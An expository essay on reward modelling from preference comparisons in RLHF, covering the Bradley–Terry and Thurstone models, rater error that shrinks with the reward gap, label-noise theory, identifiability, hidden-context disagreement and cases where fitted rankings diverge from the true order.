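# Preference noise that depends on the reward gap, and what reward models can recover from it

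## Preference comparisons and the Bradley–Terry reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgments of the models' outputs. Raters give these judgments as preference comparisons, in which they see a prompt and two outputs and pick the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, higher for better outputs. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers collect comparisons instead of scores from raters mainly because people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score either of them consistently.

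*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) assumes, based on work in psychology, that raters choose wrongly more often when the two outputs are close in value. The reward gap, Δ, is the true reward of the first output minus that of the second, for the same prompt. Under this assumption, the frequency of errors in preference data depends on Δ, which the reward model is meant to learn. How much of the true reward can be recovered from such data depends on how the error rate varies with Δ. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual assumption about this relationship.

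### How developers collect comparisons

OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, is the classic example of collecting preference comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. The developers split each ranking into pairs, so four outputs gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

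*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection of 40,476 samples, each with outputs from two different language models. Three to five annotators judged each sample on a scale from −3 (the first output is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so annotators could not declare a tie. The team kept the three judgments that agreed most closely, dropped the sample if those three were spread over more than two points, and rounded their average to a whole number. Samples with a rounded average of zero stayed in the public dataset, but the team did not train reward models on them.

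This cleaning removes the comparisons on which raters disagree most, and many of those probably have small reward gaps. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, where 1 is perfect agreement, but this figure describes only the comparisons that remained, so it is a poor guide to how often a single rater errs on a raw comparison.

Raters can also be language models. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often based on language models' verdicts, but still trains on it with the Bradley–Terry loss.

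The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference labels are judgments, which people form under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. To define rater error despite this, the theory assumes that every output has a true reward for its prompt, a fixed number that doesn't depend on the rater. The true order of two outputs is the order of their true rewards, and the rater error rate is the probability that a rater's choice contradicts that order. It is debatable whether such a number exists for a poem, for example. Without it, one can still describe how people choose but cannot call any choice mistaken.

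### The formula and where it comes from

Let p, the preference probability, be the probability that a rater drawn for the comparison chooses the first output. The Bradley–Terry model sets

$$p = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at Δ = 0. Turned round, the formula gives log(p/(1−p)) = Δ. The left-hand side is the log odds of the choice, so under this model the reward gap and the log odds are the same number.

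Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to Zermelo's 1929 work on rating tournament players and to its formal statement by Bradley and Terry in 1952. In its original form, each player has a positive strength, and a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Taking the logarithm of strength as the reward gives the formula above.

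Nothing about showing people two outputs forces their choices onto this particular curve. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, an earlier version of their work, spell out what one has to assume. Suppose a rater does not perceive the true rewards r₁ and r₂ but only r₁ + ε₁ and r₂ + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are that rater's evaluation errors. The rater picks whichever looks better, and so picks the first output when

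$$r_1 + \varepsilon_1 > r_2 + \varepsilon_2, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1 < \Delta.$$

The preference probability is therefore the probability that the difference between the two errors is less than the reward gap Δ. If that difference follows the standard logistic distribution, a symmetric bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the Gaussian, the probability is exactly σ(Δ).

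An attentive reader may object that the assumption cannot hold for three outputs at once. The error difference between the first and third outputs is the sum of two other differences, first to second and second to third, and the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. But these two differences share the second output's error, so they are not independent. Sun and colleagues point out that everything fits together if each output's error is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution familiar from the statistics of extreme values, with the same spread for all outputs. The check takes one integral:

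$$P(r_1+\varepsilon_1 > r_2+\varepsilon_2)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(t-r_1)}\,e^{-e^{-(t-r_1)}}\;e^{-e^{-(t-r_2)}}\,dt=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(\Delta).$$

The first two factors are the density of the first evaluation at t, and the third is the probability that the second evaluation is below t. If the Gumbel errors have scale b instead of 1, the same calculation gives σ(Δ/b), so writing σ(Δ) means measuring reward in units of the raters' noise scale.

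If the difference of the errors is instead a standard Gaussian, then p = Φ(Δ), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. This is the Thurstone model, which dates from 1927. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both have the form p = F(Δ) for some increasing link function F, and the analysis is harder when F is unknown.

Two of the model's assumptions restrict which preferences it can represent. First, it assumes that the error difference has the same distribution on every comparison and is centred on zero, so the better output is always the more likely choice, however small the reward gap. This would fail if many raters shared a taste for, say, confident prose. Second, it assumes that one number per output can account for every comparison. Four outputs have six pairwise preference probabilities, but the model has only three free parameters to match them. It cannot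 represent a cycle in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as Fang and colleagues note with the example of rock–paper–scissors.

### How often raters err at each gap

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater error rate depends only on the gap in true reward between the two outputs. If the better output's true reward is higher by Δ, the rater mistakenly chooses the other output with probability σ(−Δ).

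| Reward gap Δ | Better output chosen | Rater error rate | Odds in favour of the better output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 20 to 1 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 55 to 1 |

Neither output is better at a gap of zero, so 50% is the limit that the error rate approaches as the gap closes. The rate falls fastest near zero, by 23 percentage points over the first unit of gap and 15 over the second. Once the gap is wide, each further unit cuts the rate to a little over a third of what it was. Statisticians who study label noise distinguish errors that become rarer with distance from the point of indifference from errors that are equally likely for every label.

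InstructGPT's agreement figure of 72.6% can be used to estimate where real comparisons might lie on this table. Two raters who each err independently with probability e agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1−e)² + e². Setting this equal to 72.6% gives e of about 16%, or a gap of roughly 1.6. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every comparison has the same gap and that raters' errors are independent.

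### Training on the difference of two scores

A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced. In place of probabilities for the next word, a small linear layer reads the network's final internal state and produces one number, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Call this number the score, s(x, y) for prompt x and output y, to keep it apart from the true reward r. For every comparison in the dataset, training computes the score of the chosen output and the score of the rejected one, subtracts, and applies the loss

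$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - s(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The loss for each comparison is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the rater's actual choice, treating the model's scores as the true rewards. If the chosen output scores 2 higher than the other, the loss is 0.13. It is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the chosen output scores 2 lower. Each training step raises the chosen output's score relative to the other's. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability that the current scores give to the opposite choice. This is 0.12 when the chosen output leads by 2 and 0.88 when it trails by 2, so surprising labels have the largest effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as "logistic regression on reward differences".

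Suppose many raters judge the same pair and a fraction p choose the first output. Their labels push the score difference d up with total force p·σ(−d), and the other raters' labels push it down with force (1−p)·σ(d). The two balance when σ(d) = p, that is, when d equals the log odds of a rater choosing the first output. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general version. If the data are unlimited, the network is flexible enough to represent the right scores, and the preference probabilities fit a Bradley–Terry model, then minimising this loss reproduces the preference probability of essentially every pair that the data cover.

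In real reward-modelling datasets, a given output typically appears in a single comparison, so the network can score it sensibly only by generalising from similar text. For contrast, Sun and colleagues cite a public leaderboard that had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, an average of more than 26,000 per model.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to a trained reward model's score for every output to one particular prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, since (s₁ + 5) − (s₂ + 5) = s₁ − s₂. The predicted preference probabilities and the loss therefore stay the same. This also holds when the constant differs from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method for training language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, states as a lemma that two reward functions that differ only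 by a function of the prompt induce the same preference distribution.

If an answer to a medical question scores 3 and a limerick written for another prompt scores 1, the comparisons give no reason to call the medical answer better. Any link between the two scores comes from how the network generalises. InstructGPT's developers used this freedom for convenience, shifting the scores so that outputs written by their contractors averaged zero. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt is mostly harmless for the language model's later training. *Direct Preference Optimization* also shows that reward functions that differ only by such constants have the same optimal policy under the standard RLHF objective, because that training also compares outputs for the same prompt with each other.

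### What "identified" means

No number of comparisons can determine the per-prompt constant. A quantity is identified when the preference probabilities fix it uniquely, so that unlimited data of the same kind would reveal it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider what stays ambiguous "even in the infinite-data limit". They argue that no amount of preference data can distinguish two reward functions that induce exactly the same preferences.

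Even with the additive constant fixed by convention, the rewards of a set of outputs are identified only if a chain of comparisons connects them all. *ResponseRank* (2025) extends this condition to reward models, whose rewards can be meaningfully compared only across items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

Estimation from a finite sample can fail even for a quantity that is identified. If two outputs have a gap of 2, for example, 88% of raters would choose the better one. With unlimited raters, we could measure the 88% and calculate the gap from the Bradley–Terry formula. But five raters will all choose the better output about 53% of the time (0.88 to the fifth power). When they do, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the score difference grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Fang and colleagues describe the same problem for any item that wins every comparison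 it enters. More raters or regularisation (a penalty on large scores) would fix this, but neither would recover the per-prompt constant.

With one label per pair, every pair is unanimous. A reward model's scores are limited because a single network has to fit all the comparisons together, and short training helps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the most common practice is to train for one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

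The least we might hope to recover from such labels is the true order, meaning which of two outputs to a prompt has the higher true reward. A more ambitious goal is to recover how reward differences compare, for instance whether the gap between one pair of outputs is twice the gap between another pair. An even more ambitious goal is to recover the scale of reward, meaning the absolute size of a gap, which would distinguish careless raters facing a large difference from careful raters facing a small one.

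## Rater error that shrinks as the reward gap grows

One can treat preference comparisons as a classification problem with noisy labels. Each item to classify consists of a prompt and two outputs. Its clean label is the sign of Δ: positive if the first output has the higher true reward, negative if the second does. The training data contain raters' choices instead of clean labels, and the two differ whenever a rater errs. Under the Bradley–Terry model this happens with probability

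$$\sigma(-|\Delta|)=\frac{1}{1+e^{|\Delta|}}.$$

Researchers who study label noise call the rater error rate the flip probability. How much one can learn from noisy labels depends on what makes the flip probability vary.

### Kinds of label noise

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) starts from a general model of label noise and treats simpler kinds as special cases. In the general model, the probability that a label flips can depend on both the item x and its clean label, and is written ρ₊(x) when the clean label is positive and ρ₋(x) when it is negative. The paper assumes that ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) is always below 1, so every noisy label carries some information about the clean one.

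| Noise | Flip probability | What it would mean for raters |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The same constant for every item and both labels | Raters slip equally often on easy and hard comparisons |
| Class-dependent | One constant for positive labels, another for negative ones | Raters lean towards the output they read first, so they err more often when the second is better |
| Instance-dependent | ρ₊(x) = ρ₋(x) = f(x), where f is any function below 1/2 | Error rates differ between comparisons for any reason, such as subject or length |
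| Instance- and label-dependent | Any ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) that sum to less than 1 | Raters lean towards one output on some comparisons and not on others |
| Boundary-consistent | Highest where the clean label is most uncertain, lower on either side | Raters err most on near-ties |

Formally, boundary-consistent noise requires a score s(x) that orders items by their probability of a positive clean label. The flip probabilities ρ₊ and ρ₋ must depend on x only through this score. They must not fall as the score approaches the boundary between the two labels, or rise as it moves away. The difference ρ₊ − ρ₋ must also never increase with the score, which is automatic when the two are equal.

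Rater error under the Bradley–Terry model meets these conditions. The score is the reward gap, the boundary is Δ = 0, and both flip probabilities equal σ(−|Δ|). Menon and colleagues used this function in a simulation. They drew points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds, scored each point by the sum of its coordinates, took the sign of the score as the clean label, and flipped it with probability 1/(1 + e^|s|), which flips about 16% of the labels. Their algorithm, trained on 5,000 noisy examples without knowing the flip function, classified 99.46% of new points correctly.

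Most methods for cleaning preference data assume simpler noise. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods for assuming class-dependent noise even though complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. In their model, the error probability ρ(x) can vary with the item in any way, so it is instance-dependent but need not depend on the reward gap.

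### Why a threshold of one half survives

Menon and colleagues allow the clean label itself to be uncertain. Let η(x) be the probability that it is positive. The probability of a positive noisy label, which for comparisons is the preference probability p, is then

$$p(x)=\big(1-\rho_+(x)\big)\,\eta(x)+\rho_-(x)\,\big(1-\eta(x)\big).$$

The first term counts positive labels that survive and the second counts negative labels that flip. Statisticians call η the clean posterior and p the noisy posterior. When the flip probability is the same for both labels, the formula simplifies to

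$$p-\tfrac12=(1-2f)\,\big(\eta-\tfrac12\big).$$

Noise multiplies the posterior's distance from one half by 1 − 2f. Since f is below 1/2, this factor is positive, so the noisy posterior p stays on the same side of one half as the clean posterior η. If most raters choose the first output, the clean label is more likely positive than negative, even if nobody knows how the error rate varies between comparisons. Menon and colleagues use this result to bound how far a classifier trained on noisy labels can fall short on clean ones.

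No other threshold has this property. Menon and colleagues show that for any threshold t,

$$\eta>t \quad\text{exactly when}\quad p>t+f\,(1-2t).$$

The last term is zero only at t = 1/2. Suppose a developer wants to keep comparisons in which the first output is better with probability above 80%. The cut-off for p is 0.74 if the flip probability f is 10%, and 0.62 if f is 30%. A comparison with p = 0.7 passes only when f is 30%, so the developer has to know f to decide whether to keep it.

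Even the threshold of one half depends on the flip probability being the same for both labels. If an item's clean label is positive with probability 0.7, and positive labels flip 40% of the time and negative ones 10%, then the probability of observing a positive label is p = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.45, so the majority label is expected to be negative even though the clean label is more likely to be positive.

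### Reading the error rate from a split

In general, f is an unknown function that one has to estimate separately or do without. Preference comparisons are easier if each has a definite clean label, because η is then either 1 or 0. The noisy posterior becomes p = 1 − f when the first output is better and p = f when the second is. If raters also beat chance, f is the smaller of the two possible shares:

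$$f=\min(p,\,1-p).$$

If 73% of raters choose the first output, the error rate on that comparison is 27%. This holds for any link function, and even if the error rate doesn't depend on the gap.

This is a special case of a remark by Menon and colleagues. If we know how the clean posterior η varies with the score, we can solve the formula for the noisy posterior p to get the flip probability, f = (p − η)/(1 − 2η). This gives f = 1 − p when η = 1 and f = p when η = 0.

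If η is unknown and can lie strictly between 0 and 1, we have one equation with two unknowns. A preference probability of 0.6 fits η = 1 with 40% errors, η = 0.7 with 25% errors, and η = 0.6 with no errors. The minority share is therefore only an upper limit on the error rate.

p is also hard to estimate in practice, because it is a share of all possible raters and a dataset contains a handful at most. Small panels make raters look more accurate than they are. If three raters each err independently 30% of the time, the minority share among them is 0 when they all agree and one third otherwise, which averages to 21%.

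### Error or disagreement

The formula min(p, 1 − p) assumes that every comparison has one right answer. Suppose 60% of raters choose the first output and 40% choose the second. If they share a standard, 40% made a mistake. But perhaps 60% wanted a short answer and 40% wanted a thorough one, and nobody made a mistake.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat both cases with one model. They define hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Let u(a, z) be the value of output a in hidden context z. In a given context the rater always chooses the output with the higher value, so the share of choices for a over b is

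$$p(a,b)=\Pr_z\big[u(a,z)>u(b,z)\big],$$

with ties counting as half. To model error, let z be a set of independent Gaussian disturbances, one per output, added to a fixed true reward. This gives the Thurstone model. To model disagreement, let z be the identity of the rater. Either can produce a 60/40 split, and a dataset that records only the choices can't tell them apart.

Sun and colleagues' derivation of the Bradley–Terry model has the same ambiguity. The randomness comes from which annotator gets the comparison, and the formula is the same whether we call an annotator's deviation from the true reward an error or a taste.

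What the reward model should learn depends on whether raters disagree because some of them err or because their interests differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college and sometimes mentions the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 units on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), yet 80% of users choose the answer without it. Someone who assumes that all raters share a single standard would conclude that the chatbot should leave the grant out and that 20% of raters erred.

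With more than two outputs, training on such data can even overrule the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an output wins against the others. To see why, note that the loss reaches its minimum when each output's total predicted wins match its total observed wins. An output with more observed wins therefore needs a higher score. (Their proof adds a small penalty on large scores so that a minimum always exists.)

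Suppose 60% of people rank three outputs A, B, C in that order and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B. But B always beats C, while A beats C only 60% of the time. The Borda count is 0.7 for B and 0.6 for A, so B gets the higher score. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but only 40% of people prefer B to A.

Hidden context distorts the learned order less when it affects all outputs alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned order matches the order of average values if the deviations from each output's average are independent and have the same distribution for every output. They also require that small differences in deviation are possible, which is true of Gaussian and uniform noise. The Pell Grant example breaks the same-distribution condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about most other content. Siththaranjan and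 colleagues also prove that, in general, no method can always recover even the order of average values from unlimited comparisons, so average value is not identified.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested this on Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, where the source of disagreement is known because half the comparisons come from raters who judged helpfulness and half from raters who judged harmlessness. They trained models to predict a mean and a variance for each output's value, then measured the fraction of the total variation that the means explained. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two together. So mixing two standards made the labels look much noisier. The method cannot measure how much of the remaining variance is error, because in this model error is another hidden context.

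In what follows, "rater error" assumes that raters share a standard.

### How many labels are right on average

Sun and colleagues assume that a rater chooses correctly with probability ξ(|Δ|), where Δ is the reward gap and ξ can be any increasing function with values between 1/2 and 1. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are special cases. The assumption excludes comparisons that most raters get wrong, and it requires accuracy to depend only on the gap.

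Sun and colleagues set ξ(|Δ|), the probability of a correct label, to σ(β|Δ|), where the reliability β sets how strongly a rater's choices respond to the reward gap. Raters guess at random when β = 0 and approach perfect accuracy as β grows. They also assume that a language model produces both outputs independently and that the outputs' true rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with variance s². The average share of correct labels then depends only on β²s², so it rises when the outputs' rewards vary more, just as it does when raters are more reliable.

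The paper's reported accuracies appear too low. The reward gap is the difference between two independent Gaussian variables, each with variance s², so its variance is 2s². The paper's probability density includes this factor of two, but its accuracies match a gap variance of s². The last column below gives the average of σ(β|Δ|) over the correct distribution.

| β²s² | Average accuracy as printed | Average accuracy recomputed |
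|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% | 88.3% |

The first two recomputed values each appear one row lower in the printed column, as expected if a factor of two is missing. The correction does not affect the paper's argument about reliability and variety, but it matters to anyone using these figures to estimate a dataset's quality.

Average accuracy also doesn't show that errors are concentrated among pairs with small reward gaps. When β and s are both 1, pairs with a gap below 1 make up 52% of the comparisons but contain 73% of the errors. Under uniform noise with the same overall error rate, they would contain only 52% of the errors.

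### Does error really fall with the gap?

Sun and colleagues call their assumption reasonable and cite two psychology papers on human judgment (Stewart et al., 2005; Guest et al., 2016). Direct evidence from language-model outputs is harder to get because nobody observes the true reward gap, so researchers use stand-ins, such as how strongly a rater says they prefer one output.

The most relevant test is to have the same person repeat a comparison, because differences between people then can't explain any inconsistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Ten of them returned after three days and repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases they had first rated "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 they had rated "slightly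 better" (58.6%). If errors on the two occasions are independent, these figures correspond to error rates of about 15% and 29%. Both rates are probably somewhat too high, because people could also rate the answers about the same, and a tie on the second occasion did not count as a repeat.

The difference of 15 percentage points is in the expected direction, but the sample is small. The standard error is about 11 points, even if we ignore that each person contributed several comparisons. The strength ratings are also imperfect measures of the gap, because a rating of "much better" may partly reflect the error the rater made that day.

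A far larger analysis is less informative. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, used the individual judgments in HelpSteer3-Preference. They held out one annotator at a time and, when the others all preferred the same output, checked whether the held-out annotator did too. When the others' average preference strength was between 1 and 1.5 on the three-point scale, the held-out annotator agreed 96.35% of the time. Above 1.5, agreement was 100% across 3,929 judgments.

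Perfect agreement on that many judgments is suspicious, and it probably comes from the data cleaning. Wang and colleagues dropped every sample whose three retained judgments spanned more than two points. If two judgments on the same side average more than 1.5, at least one of them is a 2 or a 3. A third judgment favoring the other output would be −1 or lower, at least three points away, so the sample would have been dropped. The cleaning alone would produce 100% agreement in the stronger groups, no matter how reliable the raters were.

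Khorasani and colleagues also point out that their figures apply only where the remaining annotators were unanimous. They add that even if the effect of rated strength is real, it could mean either that the reward gap is larger or that it is only larger relative to the raters' noise on that prompt.

Agreement among annotators can indicate how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* reports an experiment on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison. A reward model that also learned from how strongly annotators agreed scored 3 percentage points higher on a separate benchmark than one trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Annotators' response times were not useful in the same way. The benchmark result is consistent with agreement rising with the reward gap, though annotators can also disagree because they want different things.

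Estimates of total noise are less useful here. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags possibly mislabelled examples, on five preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Pan and colleagues do not break these figures down by any measure of the reward gap. A flagged label is also not necessarily wrong, because they train on outputs one at a time, and a good answer that lost to a better one may look mislabelled when judged alone.

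### Language models as raters

Rater error that depends on the comparison also appears when the rater is a model. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, on comparing images from two simulated control tasks. In CartPole, where the goal is to keep a pole upright, the rater only has to compare the pole's angle. The 7-billion-parameter model chose wrongly 45.8% of the time, the 32-billion model 7.0% and the 72-billion model 0.8%. In a harder task, where a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, their error rates were 46.3%, 35.6% and 29.6%.

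Li and colleagues report that most of the mistakes involved similar images. This seems to have made them less harmful in CartPole. An agent trained on the 7-billion-parameter model's choices reached a return of −201, against −2,237 for an agent trained on labels with the same share of uniform errors (higher is better). If the errors fall mainly on near-ties, the agent can still learn from the remaining labels which states are clearly bad. For the two larger models, however, uniform errors gave the better return, and those results come from a single run each.

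Two images can look nearly the same even when one shows a much better outcome. Li and colleagues note that the ball is sometimes almost hidden behind the goal, and a rater may miss it. Error that depends on visible similarity is instance-dependent, but it is boundary-consistent only if images that look more alike also have closer rewards.

Li and colleagues also simulated noise they call margin-dependent, which differs from Bradley–Terry noise in two ways. They measured the gap between two options using the scores of the reward model in training instead of true reward. They also flipped every label where that gap fell below a chosen cut-off, whereas Bradley–Terry raters never do worse than chance. With 30% of labels flipped, a simulated cheetah learning to run reached an average return of 182, against 473 under uniform noise. A walking robot did better under margin-dependent noise, at 498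 against 363, though returns varied widely over the five runs. Since the simulated raters were always wrong on the affected pairs, these results don't show how harmful ordinary random error on near-ties would be.

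## Recovering which output is better

A developer who wants to pick the best of several answers to a prompt needs only their true order. Sun and colleagues argue on these grounds that a reward model only has to match the true reward up to an increasing transformation. A model that scores three answers 1, 2 and 50 picks the same winner as one that scores them 1, 2 and 3. The order is also the easiest thing to recover from noisy comparisons, because the argument for it doesn't use the link function. It needs four assumptions:

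1. Every pair of outputs has a true order.
2. On every pair, raters choose the better output more than half the time.
3. The model can represent the majority choice on every pair.
4. There are enough data to learn what the majority choice is.

Suppose a share p of raters choose the first output. A model that predicts the first output agrees with a share p of the labels, and a model that predicts the second agrees with 1 − p. The model that agrees with the most labels therefore predicts the majority choice on every pair, which by assumption is the better output. This holds whether the majority is 51% or 99%, and however its size varies with the reward gap. Menon and colleagues derive a threshold of one half that gives the same result when the clean labels are themselves uncertain, as long as both labels of an item flip at the same rate.

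### How a model can beat its raters

Suppose every comparison has a reward gap of 1, so that Bradley–Terry raters are right 73% of the time. A model that learns the majority choice on every pair orders all of them correctly, even though 27% of its training labels were wrong. With 25 independent labels per pair, for example, the majority is right 99.3% of the time.

Most pairs in a real dataset have only one label, so the network has to pool labels from different pairs. If accurate answers are compared with inaccurate ones on thousands of prompts, a network that can recognise accuracy can treat those comparisons as repeated labels on a single question. Pooling cancels labelling errors only if they don't follow a pattern the network can also learn.

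Menon and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to tell handwritten sixes from sevens after flipping labels at random, most often for images near the boundary between the two digits. Their algorithm classified 95.7% of new images correctly with 30% of the training labels flipped, 87.7% with 39% flipped, and 80.9% with 45% flipped. Ordinary regularised least squares did almost as well at 30% (94.5%) but much worse at 45% (68.7%). The test was somewhat easier than real comparisons because the researchers had removed the images closest to the boundary.

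A developer who can test a model only against rater choices cannot measure this improvement directly. If raters are right 73% of the time on every pair, a perfect model agrees with only 73% of fresh labels. A model that orders a share c of pairs correctly agrees with 0.73c + 0.27(1 − c) of them. A model that agrees with 70% of the labels therefore orders about 93% of pairs correctly, so treating 70% as its accuracy would greatly understate it.

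### When the majority prefers the worse output

The assumption that most raters choose the better output is the hardest of the four to justify. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) studies a general model of noisy choice in which people perceive the true difference in value plus some noise. The noise averages zero, but its distribution can have any shape and can vary from pair to pair. The paper proves that in this model, choice probabilities alone give no information about which option is better. It doesn't claim the result as new, since specialists already knew it.

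For example, suppose raters perceive the first output as better by 1 with probability 0.6 and as worse by 2 with probability 0.4. The average perceived difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the second output is better, yet the first wins 60% of choices. If the unfavourable difference were −1 instead of −2, the average would be +0.2 and the first output would still win 60%. Someone who sees only the 60% can't tell these cases apart. (Strictly, the model requires a continuous distribution with no gaps. Spreading a little probability around and between the two values satisfies this without changing the result.)

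Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give a more natural example. People choose between a certain payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing. Their attitudes to risk vary, and for a plausible range of attitudes they choose the lottery only 40% of the time. But the people who prefer the lottery prefer it strongly, so its average utility is about 0.05 higher than that of the certain payment.

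Symmetric noise rules out such cases, as does any noise that is as likely to raise the perceived difference as to lower it. The output with the higher true reward then wins most choices, however small the gap. We can't check this condition from choices, because nobody observes the perceived differences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study of risky choices in which the same data supported different theories of preference depending on whether the researchers let the amount of noise vary. They also prove that we can sometimes tell from response times which option is better, without assuming anything about the shape of the noise.

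How worrying this is depends on what true reward means. If it is an average over people with different needs, as in the Pell Grant example, lopsided differences are to be expected. If raters share a standard, there is less reason to expect them, although a shared bias can still make the majority wrong.

Experiments in which the right answer is known give the assumption some support. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalyses one in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Every participant became more likely to choose correctly as the gap widened. A curve fitted to all the participants together implies that they chose correctly about 76% of the time at the smallest nonzero gap. But people can see an angle, whereas most of them may miss a false claim in a well-written answer.

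Even if every majority is right, majorities don't always settle the order of two outputs that nobody compared directly. If most raters prefer A to C and C to B, then A is better than B, but if most prefer both A and B to C, the order of A and B remains open. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that it can be recovered under the stronger assumption that the noise has the same distribution on every pair. For example, if 80% prefer A to C and 60% prefer B to C, A must then be better than B. This again works without knowing the link function.

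### Whether the training loss finds the majority order

A true order rules out cycles. Xing looked for signs of cycles in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds around any loop of comparisons add up to zero. In the Arena data, 4.2% of the variation in log odds did not fit this rule, compared with an average of 2.5% in data simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. Fewer than 1% of the simulations reached the observed figure.

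Xing's test assumes the logistic link, so it doesn't establish Xing's conclusion that no single score per model could have produced these votes. If three outputs are spaced one unit apart and raters follow the Thurstone model, the log odds for the two adjacent pairs add up to 3.34, but the log odds for the outer pair are 3.76. The log odds around the loop then don't sum to zero, even though each output has a single true reward. The Arena result is therefore evidence against the Bradley–Terry formula, but it leaves open whether a true order exists. The evidence is also weak, since the p-value rose from 0.008 to 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

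The paper's other example is more troubling, because the fitted order is wrong even though most raters prefer the better output in every pair. Let outputs A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, perhaps because C has a flaw that is easier to notice next to B. If raters compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks B above A, again because it orders outputs by Borda count, and B wins 64% of its comparisons while A wins 60%.

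A model that minimised the number of labels it contradicts would get this right, because the order A, B, C contradicts 31% of the labels and B, A, C contradicts 37%. But gradient descent needs a smooth loss, so developers train on the Bradley–Terry loss. With that loss, a model that can represent the majority choices can still get the order wrong. It is safe if it can represent the preference probabilities themselves. Menon and colleagues note that suitable smooth losses lead to the right classifier when the model is flexible enough, but that this guarantee may not hold for a restricted class of models. Reward models are restricted in this sense, whatever the size of the network, because they give each output a single score.

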